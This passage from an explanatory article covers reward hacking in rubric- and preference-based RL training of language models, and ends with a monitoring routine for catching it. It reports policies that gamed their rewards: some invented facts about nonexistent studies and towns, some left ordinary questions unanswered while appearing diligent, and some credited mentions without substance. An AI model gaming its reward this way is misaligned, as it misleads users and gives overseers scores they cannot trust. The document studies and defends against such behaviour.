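| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while making the responses shorter recovered almost none. So the weighted sum is part of the cause. But even the best method left the policy 17 points below the untrained model, and missing criteria or other causes could explain much of the remaining gap.

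The researchers also found that they could spot the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can run the same test for any shortcut a policy might find, and fix the rubric first. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training.

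The harm isn't inevitable. When two language models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the trained model in dialogue, and in writing they did so almost every time. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a single model's overall preference is a poor substitute for asking people.

### Overall preferences under the same test

Policies also exploit reward models trained on overall preferences. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in reward came without a matching gain in quality:

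unbacked share = 1 − (gain in quality / gain in reward)

The unbacked share is the fraction of the rise in reward that is not matched by a rise in quality. If the reward rises by 2 standard deviations and quality by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. By the end of training, the share was between 41% and 66% across four combinations of policy and reward model. Quality levelled off but hardly fell. The measure of quality was the average score from two larger reward models, and separate language-model judges agreed with it on about 86% of pairs.

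The policies learned different ways to score well with two reward models, neither of which could check facts. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

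More preference data lowered the unbacked share. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, the share was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. A length penalty, however, led to worse answers than no remedy.

Another remedy is to collect new preference labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with small models. Over-optimisation decreased but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round.

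These experiments used different models, tasks and measures of quality, so they don't show whether rubrics or overall preferences are more reliable when a model is trained against them. A rubric does make some problems easier to diagnose. A developer can see that scores for disclaimers have jumped, whereas Wang and colleagues had to design special questions to discover that their policies were inventing facts. With either kind of reward, a high score isn't enough to show that the model's responses are good.

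### Revising the rubric during training

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that rubrics should change as the policy changes, so that they still distinguish between its responses.

*RARE* (2026), a method for open-ended generation, tests one rubric revision by training two copies of the same checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) for 20 steps, one on the original rubric and one on the revised rubric. The copy trained on the revised rubric scored higher in all three styles of video tested. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. Its policies beat those trained on fixed, human-written rubrics, even though the test contained none of the added criteria.

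When a model learns to write rubrics as the policy trains, the rubrics tend to become more concrete. In *EvoLM* (2026), the share of criteria that were only labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while the share containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a smaller shift in the same direction. More concrete criteria should reduce loose matching, but they won't necessarily penalise faults the rubric previously ignored.

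Revising the criteria before training can also help. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of excellent responses and add criteria that separated them. In medicine, this raised the policy's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4% and delayed the later decline. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which favours the method, though HealthBench scores also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

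In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. In their science experiment, a stronger judge scored the policy. Under ordinary training, its score peaked at 67.5 and averaged 50.4 between steps 400 and 600. Ignoring about half the criteria raised that late average to 57.4, but stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score about 10 points higher.

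### A monitoring routine

To find that peak, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the reward. A practical routine has four parts.

1. **Score fresh outputs.** Every 20 to 25 steps, have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. Score the answers with both the training verifier and a stronger judge. The stronger judge cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much, but it only had to grade occasional checkpoints. Checks should start early. Their medical policy peaked around step 240, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.
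2. **Ask people for blind overall comparisons.** Every 100 steps or so, show people who haven't seen the rubric one answer from the current policy and one from the best earlier checkpoint, in random order. Ask which is better, and only then ask why. Some comparisons should include the original model. For subjects such as medicine, the people need enough expertise and time to recognise false claims.
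3. **Repeat reference items.** To check for drift, mix the same 50 or so old answers into every round without identifying them. People's standards may rise as they see better answers, for example. If the old answers' scores stay the same while scores for fresh outputs change, the policy is the likelier cause.
4. **Decide in advance when to stop.** With 200 comparisons by different people, a current policy that is as good as the earlier checkpoint will win 87 or fewer about 4% of the time. Over eight rounds, that rule would give at least one false alarm about 27% of the time. It is safer to stop after two such results in a row, on different prompts. If the current policy would really win only 40% of comparisons, each round has about an 86% chance of catching it.

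A judge may score the old reference items as consistently as ever but overrate answers that use a new trick. The reference set therefore also needs recent answers that experts have scored carefully, added at each round without removing the old items.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes fewer resources to measure and can be used between rounds. They gave the policy the rubric in its prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's rubric scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopping points based on it fell within 100 steps of the panel's. But the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. With the strong verifier, it kept narrowing to the end of training, even though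 judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Developers may also want expert checks to affect the reward. Wang and colleagues, who measured the unbacked share, tried replacing the reward for a random fraction of responses with the quality score, minus a penalty if the reward was inflated. Checking 20% of responses produced a policy that beat its starting model 71.4% of the time. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large produced a win rate of 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% with no checks. A check that influences training is no longer independent evidence, so the monitoring set has to stay separate.

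What to change depends on which scores disagree.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training verifier's score rises, but the stronger judge's score on the same rubric doesn't | The verifier credits criteria that the policy hasn't met | Reword those criteria or use a better verifier |
| Both rubric scores rise, but people prefer the earlier checkpoint | The rubric omits something, or easy points outweigh important ones | Use people's reasons to add criteria or change how they combine |
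| Nearly every response meets a criterion | The criterion no longer separates responses | Add a harder one, and keep the old one as a requirement |
| Scores for the reference items change | The judge has drifted | Recalibrate the judge and rescore recent outputs |

Developers can test the routine by introducing a known fault. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased verifiers so that they could identify when a policy began to exploit the biases. If a short run with a verifier that favours bullet points doesn't trigger an alarm, the routine needs more comparisons or more frequent ones.

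A revised rubric also needs checking before it replaces the old one. *SkillCoach* (2026), a system for evaluating AI agents, keeps numbered versions of each rubric and accepts a change only if it passes validation. A chatbot developer could require the new version to rank the reference answers correctly and then beat the old one in a short side-by-side run, as in *RARE*. Training should then resume from a checkpoint before the decline, or from the original model. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, restarting from the original model each round was robust, while policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.
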